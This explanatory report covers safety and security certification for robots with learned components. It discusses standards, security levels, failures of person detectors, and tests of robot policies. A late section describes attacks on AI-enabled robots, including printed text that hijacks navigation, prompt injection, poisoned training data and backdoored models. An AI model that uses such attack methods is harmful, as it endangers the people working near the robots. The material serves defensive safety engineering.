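Following these standards is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it. ISO and IEC write standards but do not certify products. Commercial testing companies such as TÜV SÜD and UL Solutions issue certificates, usually at the maker's request and expense. A certificate for a robot arm under Part 1 of ISO 10218 does not cover the integrator's work, which falls under Part 2.

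In Europe, makers of most industrial robots can currently declare for themselves that their robots meet the legal requirements, without a certificate from a testing company. Since September 2026, a machine that meets the new ISO 10218 has been presumed to satisfy the legal requirements that the standard covers, under *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026). The list of standards that provides this presumption expires on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the current directive.

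A declaration is reliable only if the assessment behind it is sound. *Machines mobiles autonomes* (2026), from the French occupational safety institute INRS, warns that manufacturers are selling autonomous mobile machines as compliant although the technology is not fully mature.

### Why learned components do not fit

According to ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), mature standards for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly, do not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The report's list of problems includes the lack of a specification written in advance, the difficulty of separating one behaviour from another and the limits of test coverage.

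The V-model starts with a specification that engineers can refine until it becomes code. For the person detector, they can write "detect every person within five metres", but they cannot refine that into rules about pixels. If the training data contain no crouching people, the detector may miss them without violating any detailed requirement that a reviewer could check.

Traceability also fails, because the detector's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts together. A reviewer can point to the line of code that cuts the power, but not to the weights that detect crouching people. Retraining the detector to recognise crouching people may also change how it responds to standing people.

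Code coverage is easy to achieve but gives the reviewer very little information. A typical detector performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every image, so running it on one picture of an empty aisle may execute nearly every line of the program and achieve almost complete statement coverage, even though the test includes no people.

The existing standards remain useful for the conventional software around the model, such as the code that loads images and passes on results. Ordinary tests can show that this code runs the model correctly, but not that the model has learned to recognise people. ISO/IEC adds that if a model continues to learn during use, its behaviour moves away from what the engineers tested.

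### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

TR 5469 considers AI that performs a safety function, AI-controlled equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and AI that helps engineers develop a safety function. It then divides these uses into levels according to how much influence the AI has. The examples in this table apply the levels to the warehouse robot:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
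|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make its decisions | The person detector triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | A learned model reports that the scanner's window is getting dirty |
| B1 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function can make automated decisions | An AI tool writes code for the safety controller |
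| B2 | Helps only in development, and the function cannot make automated decisions | An AI tool helps design a warning display |
| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The policy decides how close the robot drives to people |
| D | Works outside the safety function and cannot affect it | An isolated computer reads barcodes |

The policy is at level C, even though the scanner and safety controller are wired separately, because it can change how often the safety system has to act. ISO/IEC gives an AI technique with this effect as an example of level C. A policy that drives towards people more often will trigger more stops. If an update doubled the number of times the switch opens, from 96,000 to 192,000 a year, the switch's mean time to dangerous failure would fall from about 104 years to 52. The hardware evidence therefore depends on an assumption about how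 the policy behaves.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes, which are unrelated to the two classes of robot in ISO 10218. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. A small decision tree that an engineer can read might qualify. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can still identify the properties it needs and suitable methods for achieving them. For Class III, no adequate set of properties and methods is known. The person detector would be Class II at best, and anyone who wanted to use it at level A1 would have to justify the chosen properties and methods.

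The report offers guidance but sets no requirements. Nemko, a testing company, notes that nobody can certify a product against it alone. ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, to follow it. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 will give guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 will provide examples. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. BSI expects it to include general advice on how security threats can affect the safety of AI systems. Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026, and the text can still change considerably at this stage.

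## How does a security certificate relate to a safety certificate?

A robot's safety certificate depends on the assumption that nobody has tampered with the robot's safety functions. A security certificate can help justify that assumption but cannot replace the safety certificate. Safety and security assessors examine different things and grade them on scales that do not convert into each other.

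### What IEC 62443 examines

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, including those in robots and chemical plants. Two parts apply to companies that make components for these systems. Part 4-1 covers how a company develops and maintains its products, and Part 4-2 covers the security features of those products.

Part 4-1 contains 47 requirements in eight areas, which appear on a certificate that TÜV NORD (2025) issued to Siemens. The areas include security management, design, testing, updates, instructions for users and the handling of reported problems. Siemens met 46 of the requirements, and TÜV NORD judged the other not applicable.

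The certificate also gives a maturity level from 1 to 4, which grades how well the company has established its process. Siemens reached level 4. A certificate from TÜV Rheinland puts a Mitsubishi Electric factory at level 2 and limits that finding to the factory at the listed address. Maturity levels are easy to confuse with security levels, which grade how strong an attacker a product can resist.

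A process certificate does not show that any particular robot is secure. Universal Robots' download page *Cyber Security Management Certificate* lists the company's arms by model, but the certificate itself confirms that the parent company, Teradyne Robotics, has a secure development process.

Part 4-2 examines the product. Its requirements fall into seven areas, called foundational requirements, and become stricter as the security level (SL) rises from 1 to 4. IEC 62443 describes each level by the attacker it is meant to resist:

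| Security level | Attacker | Possible example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes a breach casually or by accident | A technician plugs a laptop into the wrong network |
| 2 | Someone acting deliberately, with simple means, few resources and general skills | A former employee tries a list of common passwords |
| 3 | Someone with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems | A criminal group that has studied this model of robot |
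| 4 | Someone with sophisticated means, extensive resources and strong motivation | A foreign intelligence service |

The rules for identifying human users show how the levels differ. At level 1, the product must identify and authenticate users, but several technicians may share an account. At level 2, it must be able to tell each person apart, and at level 3 it must also support a second proof of identity, such as a code from a token.

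A product certificate gives the level the product can reach. The integrator still has to decide which level the installation needs and configure the product to achieve it. If the owner of a level 2 robot gives everyone the same password, the robot no longer has level 2 protection in practice.

SIST's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026) is a draft amendment to the European version of Part 4-2, meant to align the standard with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. It would redefine a security level as a "set of security measures that supports a degree of risk reduction" and add a full method for evaluating products, with acceptance criteria for each requirement.

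### How far SROS2 meets the requirements

The table below compares the security controls in ROS 2 with the seven foundational requirements, using the detailed requirements listed in the draft.

| Foundational requirement | What SROS2 contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | Certificates for ROS 2 processes | Logins for technicians and limits on failed attempts |
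| Use control | Permissions for each topic | Records of who did what, and control of diagnostic ports |
| System integrity | Rejection of altered messages | Altered programs, firmware and start-up files |
| Data confidentiality | Encryption of messages | Images and private keys stored on the robot |
| Restricted data flow | Limits on which topics a process can use | Firewalls and separate networks |
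| Timely response to events | Nothing, because ROS 2 does not use the DDS logging plugin | Accessible logs and continuous monitoring |
| Resource availability | Nothing | Protection against flooding, backups and recovery |

A ROS 2 robot can still get a certificate, because the operating system or other software can fill these gaps. SIST also allows a component to rely on the system around it, for example by using a central login service instead of keeping its own list of users. The integrator then has to provide that service.

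Two of the integrity requirements resemble safety requirements. "Input validation" requires the product to check the syntax, length and content of the data it receives. ROS 2 checks only the type of each field, so the developer has to add a check that rejects, for example, a velocity command of 50 metres per second. Input validation would still accept a wrong but plausible position for a worker.

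"Deterministic output" requires that a product can put its outputs into a predetermined state when it cannot keep operating normally. The wheel node does this by stopping the wheels after half a second without a command. But the requirement does not ensure that the chosen state is safe. Zero speed, for example, would be a poor choice for a robot that has to balance.

### Techman Robot's certificate

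Techman Robot (2026), a Taiwanese company that makes robot arms with built-in cameras and image-recognition software, announced in October 2026 that its TM AI Cobot S Series had received an IEC 62443-4-2 certificate at security level 2. The testing company DEKRA did the assessment.

Similar DEKRA certifications show what such an assessment involves. DEKRA (2026) wrote that it had assessed the security functions of industrial computers from Moxa, another Taiwanese company, against the requirements for components when it certified them at the same level. A third company, Axiomtek, first obtained a Part 4-1 certificate for its development process. DEKRA then confirmed that one of Axiomtek's computers implemented all applicable level 2 requirements in the seven areas, according to PR Newswire's *艾訊通過 DEKRA 德凱獨立評估 取得 IEC 62443-4-2 SL2 工控網路安全證書* (2026).

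The applicable security requirements depend on how the product is configured. A robot arm without a wireless connection does not need controls on wireless access, but it would need them if a wireless adapter were added later. A buyer should therefore ask which requirements the assessor left out as not applicable and which hardware and software versions the certificate covers.

Techman also scans its robot software for known flaws in components from other suppliers. Its *TMflow 2.26 Third-Party Vulnerability Risk Mitigation* reports no critical or high-severity findings in any identified component. The scan gives useful evidence about flaws known on the day it was run, but it cannot find a flaw that nobody has reported yet.

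The arm's safety functions have a separate certificate from a different company. Techman Robot's *Improvement of TM AI Cobot S Series' Safety* (2023) lists 31 of them, including emergency stops and limits on joint speed and force. TÜV NORD certified all 31 at PL d with a category 3 structure, and none of them uses the arm's cameras.

A factory that wants to use the arm near people needs evidence from several places:

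| Claim | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|
| The arm can refuse program changes from someone without a valid login | DEKRA's security assessment |
| The arm stops when a joint exceeds its speed limit | TÜV NORD's safety assessment |
| The speed limit is low enough for this task | The integrator's risk assessment |
| The factory has set up the logins and separated the networks | An inspection of the installation |
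| The image-recognition software notices a hand among the parts | Neither certificate |

Part 4-2 does not require image recognition to be accurate. An assessor can check that only authorised people can replace the trained model, but a model that fails to detect one in ten hands would still pass that check.

KUKA reached level 2 before Techman, with its new operating system and controller. KUKA (2026) announced this in July and described itself as the first in robotics to do so. It reported conformity with ISO 10218-1 as a separate achievement.

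### The cybersecurity clause in ISO 10218

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, now also requires a cybersecurity risk assessment, as a member of the ISO committee who works for the chip maker Analog Devices explains in ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*. For the method, ISO 10218 refers to IEC TS 63074, a technical specification on security and machine safety, which in turn refers to IEC 62443. The cybersecurity clause in Part 2, which covers the finished application, is 5.2.16, according to IDEC.

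The committee member wanted more emphasis on IEC 62443, but acknowledges a long-running dispute over whether safety standards should cover security at all. The committee is preparing ISO 20218-3 to expand on the limited guidance in ISO 10218.

Testing companies already assess robots against these requirements. In February 2026, SGS confirmed that a series of robot arms by the Chinese maker Dobot met all the cybersecurity elements of ISO 10218-1, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). The assessment covered threat modelling, access control, secure communication, protection of settings and software updates. SGS also helped Dobot find vulnerabilities and refine the design, which probably improved the arms but made SGS less independent as an assessor.

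IEC TS 63074 covers how an attack could degrade a safety function. For the warehouse robot, an assessor would start with the stop and work through each part of its chain. Suppose the laser scanner has a network port for changing its settings. An intruder who learned the password could shrink the protective field from two metres to 20 centimetres. The scanner, controller and switches would all keep working, with the same dangerous failure rate as before, but the robot would stop too late.

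The assessor would also ask whether someone could load a new program into the safety controller or overload it with network traffic. Each realistic attack needs a countermeasure, such as disconnecting the controller's port after installation or requiring a physical key to change the settings.

The same intruder might steal the warehouse's stock list from the robot's main computer. The assessment under IEC TS 63074 would exclude this security incident because it does not affect the stop. A general security certificate covers both kinds of attack, so some of the work behind it is unrelated to preventing injuries.

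The technical report IEC TR 63069 advises safety engineers to evaluate safety functions on the assumption that the security measures are effective. In a safety case, the goal that the base stops in time would include the assumption that nobody has altered the scanner's settings or the controller's program. The author could turn that assumption into a claim and support it with security certificates for the scanner and controller, plus an inspection of how the integrator installed them. A certificate for the arm would contribute very little, because the arm is not one of the components that stop the base.

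### Failure rates and attackers

A security level cannot be added to a dangerous failure rate, because only the failure rate measures how often something happens. At the invented rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour used earlier for the stop, a thousand robots running continuously would have about 1.75 dangerous failures a year, spread across different robots and days. Security level 2 describes the sort of attacker a product should resist, but not how often such attackers appear or succeed.

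Engineers can estimate a switch's failure rate by testing a sample, because the switches in the warehouse will wear out in much the same way. The rate of successful attacks is harder to estimate because attackers change their behaviour. If someone publishes a working attack on the scanner, all thousand robots could lose their stop function on the same night, even though the scanner's hardware is as reliable as before.

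Redundancy illustrates the same problem. If two independent channels each have a one in 10,000 chance of being out of order at a given moment, the chance that both are out of order is one in 100 million. But if both channels accept the same stolen password, an intruder who can disable one can disable the other just as easily. The failures are then no longer independent, so multiplying the two probabilities is wrong.

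A system's security level cannot be calculated from the levels of its components, as its failure rate can. A level 2 arm connected to a level 2 scanner does not necessarily make a level 2 cell, because the integrator may have left an unprotected router between them. IEC 62443 has a separate part, 3-3, for assessing complete systems.

A safety case can still use both grades to support separate claims. The failure rate helps support the claim that random faults rarely disable the stop, and the security assessment helps support the claim that attackers of a stated kind cannot disable it. The author then has to justify the choice of attacker, just as the required performance level has to be justified in the risk assessment.

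### The black channel

Safety messages often travel over networks that nobody has certified for safety. Engineers call such a network a "black channel" because they treat it as a black box that may do anything to a message, and they rely on the devices at each end to detect errors. The alternative, a "white channel", requires safety evidence for the network itself.

ELE Times reports that the previous edition of ISO 10218 had no requirements for sending safety data over a network. The new edition focuses on the black channel. It treats the network between the robot's controller and joints differently from the network that connects the robot to other machines.

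Suppose the warehouse has a control desk with an emergency stop button that works over Wi-Fi. The desk sends the robot's safety controller a "run" message every 50 milliseconds while nobody is pressing the button. Each message carries a sequence number and a checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the message. The safety controller checks for three kinds of error:

- A gap or repetition in the sequence numbers means that a message is missing or duplicated.
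- A checksum that does not match means that the message has changed on the way.
- If no valid message arrives for 150 milliseconds, the connection has failed or become too slow.

In the last case, the controller stops the base. By then, a base moving at 1.5 metres per second has travelled 22.5 centimetres since the last valid message. A loss of messages has the same effect as pressing the button, so a broken router cannot prevent a stop.

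Designers commonly allot 1% of a safety function's permitted dangerous failure rate to communication. At PL d, the limit for the whole function is 10⁻⁶ per hour, so communication errors that the checks miss may contribute up to 10⁻⁸ per hour. The calculation assumes that errors occur by chance.

A checksum can reveal accidental changes to a message, but an attacker can recalculate it to match a deliberate change. Suppose a message consists of the sequence number 41 followed by 0 for "stop" or 1 for "run", and the checksum is the remainder after dividing by 97. The stop message is 410 and its checksum is 22. If interference turns 410 into 418, the receiver rejects the message because the checksum should be 30. But an attacker who changes 410 to 411 can also change the checksum to 23, and the receiver will accept the message as a valid instruction to run. Real safety protocols use longer checksums,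 but anyone who knows the method can still calculate them.

The defence is an authentication code that depends on a secret key, such as the code DDS Security attaches to messages. An attacker without the key cannot calculate the right code for 411 but can still block the message, so the timeout has to stay even on an encrypted network.

A common solution is to put the complete safety message, with its own checksum and sequence number, inside an authenticated message. The existing safety argument remains valid because it already assumes that everything between the two ends is unreliable, which now includes the security software. If that software crashes, the timeout stops the robot.

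Security and safety are also certified separately for networks. *UL Solutions Certifies EtherCAT's Cyber Resilience* (IEN Europe, 2026) reports that in April 2026 UL Solutions certified that EtherCAT, a network widely used to connect controllers and motors, meets security level 2 without modification. A robot that sends safety messages over EtherCAT still needs a safety protocol on top of it.

### Safety certificates for middleware

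Some suppliers offer middleware for ROS 2 robots that has its own safety certificate. eProsima's Safe DDS works with ROS 2, and version 3.0 is certified under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, at ASIL D, the strictest of its four levels. According to a post Lander wrote on the ROS forum on the supplier's behalf, Apex.OS Cert, which is based on ROS 2, is also certified under ISO 26262, up to ASIL D.

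These certificates cover mistakes in the middleware, not attacks on it. The assessor examines how the supplier specified, wrote and tested the software. This provides evidence that a design error is unlikely to make the middleware lose a message, run out of memory or disturb other programs. Safe DDS can also listen on several network channels at once, so one broken connection doesn't have to interrupt the messages.

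With a black channel, the middleware does not need a safety certificate for the stop to be safe. A certificate can still be worth having, because more reliable messages mean fewer unnecessary stops. It matters more if a developer wants to run part of a safety function on the same computer as the middleware, because uncertified middleware could overwrite the function's memory or use up its processing time.

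A car certificate does not transfer automatically to a robot. ASILs depend partly on whether a driver could avoid the accident, and a warehouse robot has no driver. There is also no official rule for converting ASIL D into a performance level. An assessor may accept much of the same evidence for the robot, but someone has to compare it with the requirements of ISO 13849-1 or IEC 61508.

Lander describes Apex.OS Cert as a "Safety Element out of Context", ISO 26262's term for a part that a supplier develops without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The supplier makes assumptions about the rest of the system, such as the processor and operating system, and the integrator has to check that they hold. If the supplier assumed a different operating system and the warehouse robot runs the middleware on desktop Linux, the certificate no longer supports the integrator's claim.

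Switching to Safe DDS also means rechecking the security features, as with any change of DDS product. Even if the middleware worked perfectly, it would still deliver any dangerous command the policy issued.

### Conflicts between safety and security measures

IEC TR 63069 recommends that safety and security measures should not undermine each other. In practice, they sometimes pull in opposite directions.

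**Authentication and stop commands.** Under IEC 62443-3-3, authentication must not prevent a safety function from starting, and accounts needed for essential functions must not be locked, even temporarily. A security engineer may want every command to come from an authenticated user, but a worker who sees a colleague trapped under a robot arm must be able to stop it without entering a password. Part 4-2 applies the same principle to components, so the emergency stop button on a robot's handheld control panel must still work when the screen is locked.

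Anyone may press the stop button, but only an authorised person should be able to restart the robot. Techman Robot points out that a faulty reset could restart the arm while someone who has walked through a light curtain is standing inside the cell, which is a reason to treat the reset as a safety function too.

Stops sent over a network need more care. If a robot accepts stop messages from anyone, it is easy to disrupt, but if it requires a valid certificate, it might ignore a genuine stop after the certificate expires. The Wi-Fi desk in the earlier example avoids this problem by authenticating the permission to run. When the certificate expires, the "run" messages become invalid and the robot stops.

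**Encryption and delay.** The extra milliseconds for encrypting each message are usually harmless, but a rare long delay may be a problem. Suppose the desk and the robot occasionally need 300 milliseconds to agree on new keys. With a timeout of 150 milliseconds, the robot would stop each time. The integrator could raise the timeout to 450 milliseconds, but the robot would then travel 67.5 centimetres instead of 22.5 before it reacted to a lost connection.

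A better solution is to agree on new keys in advance, while the old ones still work. Stop messages rarely need to be secret, so the integrator can also authenticate them without encrypting them, which DDS Security allows. The stopping distance calculation should include any remaining delay.

If a robot stops whenever messages fail to arrive, an attacker can easily stop it, for example by jamming the Wi-Fi. Stopping is still normally the right compromise for the warehouse robot, because a stationary robot is less dangerous than one that keeps moving after it loses its connection.

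Repeated stops still cause problems. If an attacker triggered ten an hour, day and night, the switches in the earlier example would wear out almost twice as fast. Workers who are tired of the interruptions may also bypass the protective device. And stopping can itself be dangerous if the robot is carrying a heavy load or balancing on two legs.

The usual answer is to keep the stop and choose its form carefully. On Techman Robot's arms, most protective stops halt the arm but leave the power on so that the motors can hold it in position. A separate function monitors the joints and cuts the power if they move too far. The integrator should also record each stop and its cause, so that someone can spot a pattern and look for an intruder or a faulty router.

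The simplest way to avoid many of these conflicts is to separate the safety functions from the rest of the network. *Security for Safety* (Willert, 2026) recommends putting them on separate hardware in their own network segment, with strict control over what can enter it. IEC 62443 calls such segments "zones" and the connections between them "conduits". For simple machines, Willert suggests safety relays with no network connection, which a remote attacker cannot reach.

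Maintenance staff still want to know which button or light curtain stopped the machine. Willert's solution lets the safety zone send diagnostic data out but blocks outside access to the safety functions. Separation also makes security updates less disruptive, because the integrator can patch the main computer without changing the safety controller.

Willert works for Pilz, which sells safety relays and controllers, so the advice also suits its business. The advice still fits the warehouse robot well, because the robot's scanner and safety controller already work without ROS 2. Willert's claim that operators then need no in-depth knowledge of security is less convincing, because Willert also says in the article that someone must maintain the separation throughout the machine's life. A technician could undo the separation by connecting the scanner's settings port to the warehouse Wi-Fi for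 convenience.

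## Why can a secured robot still be unsafe?

Security controls check who sent a message and whether anyone changed it, but not whether its contents are true. Suppose a worker is crouching beside a warehouse shelf, in plain view of the robot's camera, but the person detector misses her and publishes an empty list of people. The policy receives the list and swings the arm through the space where she is crouching.

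The message was authentic, authorised, encrypted and wrong, although every security control worked:

| Control | What it verified | Why it did not catch the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The sender holds the person detector's private key | The genuine detector made the mistake |
| Access control | The detector may publish the positions of people | Permission to publish does not depend on being right |
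| Authentication code | Nobody changed the list on its way | The list was already wrong when it left |
| Encryption | Nobody without the key could read the list | Secrecy has no bearing on accuracy |
| Input validation | The list has the right format and plausible values | An empty list is normal, because the aisle is often empty |

To catch the mistake, the robot would need a way to compare the list with the warehouse itself, such as a second sensor. The laser scanner does this for the base but not for the arm. A longer encryption key or a higher security level would not help the robot catch the mistake.

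### Failures without an attacker

Failures that need no attacker fall into several classes:

- **Conditions missing from training.** The detector's training images contain almost no crouching people, so it misses the worker.
- **A missing or badly stated requirement.** The developers train the policy to deliver boxes quickly, but nobody specifies how far the arm must stay from a person's face.
- **Confident error.** The detector classifies a worker's sleeve as packaging with a score of 0.98 out of 1. A rule that slows the robot when scores are low therefore has no effect.
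- **Misuse of a correct output.** The detector gives a worker's position relative to the camera, but the policy's software treats it as relative to the base, half a metre away.
- **Competent but hazardous behaviour.** The policy delivers every box on time by passing close behind people at full speed.

These classes overlap. Hazardous competence often results from a missing requirement, but it can also occur when the developers stated the requirement and training did not achieve it.

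Requirements are easy to miss because people rarely need to spell them out for each other. McDermid and colleagues point out that a person given a loosely defined job, such as driving from York to London, fills in the details while doing it. Developers of an autonomous machine transfer those decisions to a computer that doesn't understand the context as a human would.

### Missed workers

Agarwal, Chandra Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, studied a case very close to that of the crouching worker. They work for Gritt Robotics, whose robots move among crews on solar construction sites. Only 84 of the 3,762 examples in their image library, or about 2%, showed a person kneeling, squatting or bending deeply.

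Part of the shortage may come from the data-preparation software, which estimates the position of each person's joints and discards uncertain estimates. By four alternative measures, people in low poses passed this filter at 26% to 66% of the rate for everyone else. The researchers had not checked those measures by hand on the rejected images, but the results suggest that the filter, which is meant to improve the data, removes some of the people a robot most needs to detect.

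They also rendered 200 simulated construction scenes to test a detector's recall, the share of people present that it finds. The detector found 54.6% of the standing figures, and its recall was about 17 percentage points lower when the same figures were in poses from the library. In a subset of 130 people, a gap of 18 to 25 points remained after the researchers matched the figures' heights in the image, so the gap does not seem to be explained by crouching people looking shorter.

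The absolute numbers are probably worse than a commercial product's, because this was a small detector fine-tuned on 200 photographs. Factors other than posture also affected its recall, which rose by about 17 points when the original human figures were replaced with different ones, all upright.

A change that reduces a person detector's false alarms can also make it miss more people. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) uses real sensor data to compare two versions of a learned detector based on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The version that used distance alone found 642 people, missed 77 and raised 101 false alarms. The version that also used the strength of the reflected light raised 11 false alarms, but it found 598 people and missed 126. A team whose robot keeps stopping for tree trunks and rubbish bins might well prefer the second version,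 although it misses more people.

Partly hidden people are also harder to detect. In road images, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that hiding a joint in the lower body raised pedestrian detectors' miss rates by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for parts of the head. Typically, the pedestrian was behind a low, wide obstacle such as a car. In a warehouse, a loaded pallet could hide a worker's lower body in the same way.

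A robot that misses a person in one image need not cause an accident, because its camera takes many images per second. But a worker who is crouching in one image is usually still crouching in the next, so the robot is likely to miss them in several images in a row.

The rest of the system can also respond too late to a correct detection. *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection* (2026) describes software that labels a video clip unsafe when it detects a worker under a load in at least 10 of 15 frames within one second. That rule is sensible for labelling clips, but if an engineer copied it for collision avoidance, at 1.5 metres per second the warehouse robot would travel about a metre before reacting, however good the detector was.

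### Changes in camera, layout and wording

Most tests of how well learned policies cope with changed conditions have used vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these models on simulated tabletop tasks, such as picking up a can of soup, and changed one condition at a time.

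Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSnap*, did a similar test on real robot arms. They trained a model called π0.5 with 30 demonstrations of each of ten tasks, then ran 30 trials per task under each condition. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for two of the simulated models and the real arms:

| Condition | π0, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | π0.5, real |
|---|---|---|---|
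| Unchanged | 94.2 | 97.1 | 32.7 |
| Different camera position | 15.8 | 59.7 | 13.3 |
| Different starting position of the arm | 6.6 | 37.2 | 5.7 |
| Different object layout | 70.4 | 77.1 | 16.7 |
| Different lighting | 79.6 | 85.8 | 26.3 |
| Different background | 78.5 | 92.4 | 29.0 |
| Reworded instruction | 61.0 | 81.5 | Not tested |

The changes were not identical in the two studies, but in both, moving the camera or the arm hurt performance much more than changing the light. A technician who remounts the warehouse robot's camera after cleaning could therefore invalidate test results without touching the software.

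Some of these models seem to have learned where an object usually is rather than how to find it. Fei and colleagues found that adding distracting objects had little effect on several models, but moving the target had a large effect. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), swapping the positions of objects reduced success to zero on all five tasks tested, despite strong results in the original layout.

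High scores on reworded instructions can also be misleading, because a model can get them by largely ignoring the instructions, as OpenVLA-OFT did in tests by Fei and colleagues. On one group of tasks, it did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the instruction named a different object, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object.

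Models that do use the words of an instruction can be sensitive to how it is phrased. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording the instruction without changing its meaning cut π0.5's success rate on simulated two-armed tasks by 63.6% relative to its starting level. Because that level was only 12.6%, the result is little evidence about models that perform well to begin with.

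Conditions can also change while the robot is working. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) compared 8,000 pairs of simulated runs for each of 14 policies. Both runs in a pair began with the same movements, but then something changed in one of them, such as the position of the target. A single change reduced the success rate by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, depending on the policy. For π0.5, the rate fell from 79.7% to 65.7%.

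In a separate experiment, moving the camera before the run began cut the success rate from 79.5% to 51.3% for π0.5 and from 68.2% to 1.3% for X-VLA, but only from 72.5% to 68.8% for a third model. A safety case therefore needs tests of the particular model on the robot, because results for another model may not predict how it will perform.

Good results under one kind of change are poor evidence of good results under another. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost only 1.6 percentage points under different lighting and none under reworded instructions, but a different camera position cut its success rate from 88.6% to 9.8%.

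Replacing the model with readable code does not necessarily solve the problem. *SEAR* (2026) tested robot control programs written by an AI agent. The programs succeeded in 94.4% of runs in familiar scenes, 66.0% with hardware faults and 47.7% after changes to the scene.

Performance is improving, however. In the tests by Zhang, Yi and colleagues, adding simulated demonstrations to the training data raised π0.5's success rate with a moved camera from 13.3% to 31.7%. A newer model, *WLA³* (2026), averaged 81.9% on six real tasks with unfamiliar object positions, lighting and backgrounds, 15.7 percentage points more than π0.5.

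### Successful but unsafe

None of these percentages is an injury rate. A robot that fails to pick up a can may stop, which is usually harmless, while one that succeeds may knock something over on the way. *SafeStage* (2026) gives an example in which a robot moves a can to a plate and causes a bottle to fall. A conventional test counts the run as a success because the can reached the plate.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in simulation. It kept the original tasks and checked each run against safety limits, such as maximums of 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement by a nearby object and 15 degrees of tilt for a carried object. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, yet broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of runs. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke a limit.

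Many of these violations, such as pushing a salt shaker 6 millimetres, would not hurt anyone, and the simulated scenes contained no people. But the study shows that task success is a poor substitute for measuring safety. One model's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than an older model's, but it stayed within the limits in 72.0% of runs, compared with 77.4% for the older model.

Mobile robots have the same problem. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested six navigation programs that follow written directions through simulated buildings. Between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful runs included contact with an obstacle. The usual simulator setting partly hid the problem by letting the robot slide along whatever it hit. When obstacles blocked the robot instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points.

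Pham and colleagues also looked for warning signs of a collision. Depth measurements and the robot's recent movements were more informative than the scores the programs gave to their own possible actions. This is a reason not to rely on a policy's confidence to reveal its mistakes.

### Attacks through ordinary inputs

Some attacks exploit the same weaknesses without breaking any security control. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has published a classification of attacks on AI. It includes misleading inputs, corrupted training data and prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model to follow unwanted instructions, according to the OECD. The table applies security controls to four such routes:

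| Route | What security controls can stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading objects or text in the camera's view | Changes to the image after the camera sends it | A genuine image of the misleading object |
| Harmful instructions | Commands from people without a valid login | Commands from authorised users, or from anyone nearby if the robot accepts speech |
| Poisoned training data | Unauthorised changes to the stored data | Harmful examples already present when the developer accepted the data |
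| Altered model weights | Replacement of the approved file, if the robot checks its signature | A model that was already compromised when the developer signed it |

*Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (UC Santa Cruz, 2026) showed that printed text could change a robot's decisions without any intrusion into its software. The attacks succeeded in up to 95.5% of attempts against aerial object tracking and 81.8% against a driving system. Printed signs also overrode the navigation of a small robotic car in a university building. One of the tested models was GPT-4o, which is now old, so current models may respond differently.

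The researchers suggest looking for ways to authenticate text that a robot reads in its surroundings. That might stop false instructions but would not help with misleading images. The safety case has to consider misleading objects even if an attack is unlikely, because a life-size poster of a person could confuse the detector by accident.

A more capable robot can be more dangerous when it is given harmful instructions. An authorised worker might tell the warehouse robot to lift a heavy box over a colleague's head. *HazardArena* (2026) tests whether a policy can distinguish what it can do from what it should not do. In the unsafe versions of its tasks, success means causing the hazard, so a policy that follows every instruction well gets the worst safety result.

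Security measures can do more to protect training data and weights, although SROS2 does not protect either. The developer can restrict access to the data, record where each part came from and sign the finished model. The robot can then reject any file whose signature does not match. But a signature only shows that the file has not changed since someone signed it.

Checking the data before training is difficult because of their volume and variety. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn that developers often use demonstrations from diverse and possibly unvetted sources. One widely used collection contains about one million demonstrations from 21 institutions. A poisoned model may also behave normally in most tests and fail only under conditions the attacker chose, so a good average result does not rule out tampering.

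### Ordinary accidents

Most robot accidents may have ordinary causes, such as a failed brake, a bypassed guard or a worker entering a cell during maintenance. If so, that is a good reason not to let work on learned components displace work on brakes and guards. Research on humanoids, at least, has not neglected physical hazards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity and standards.

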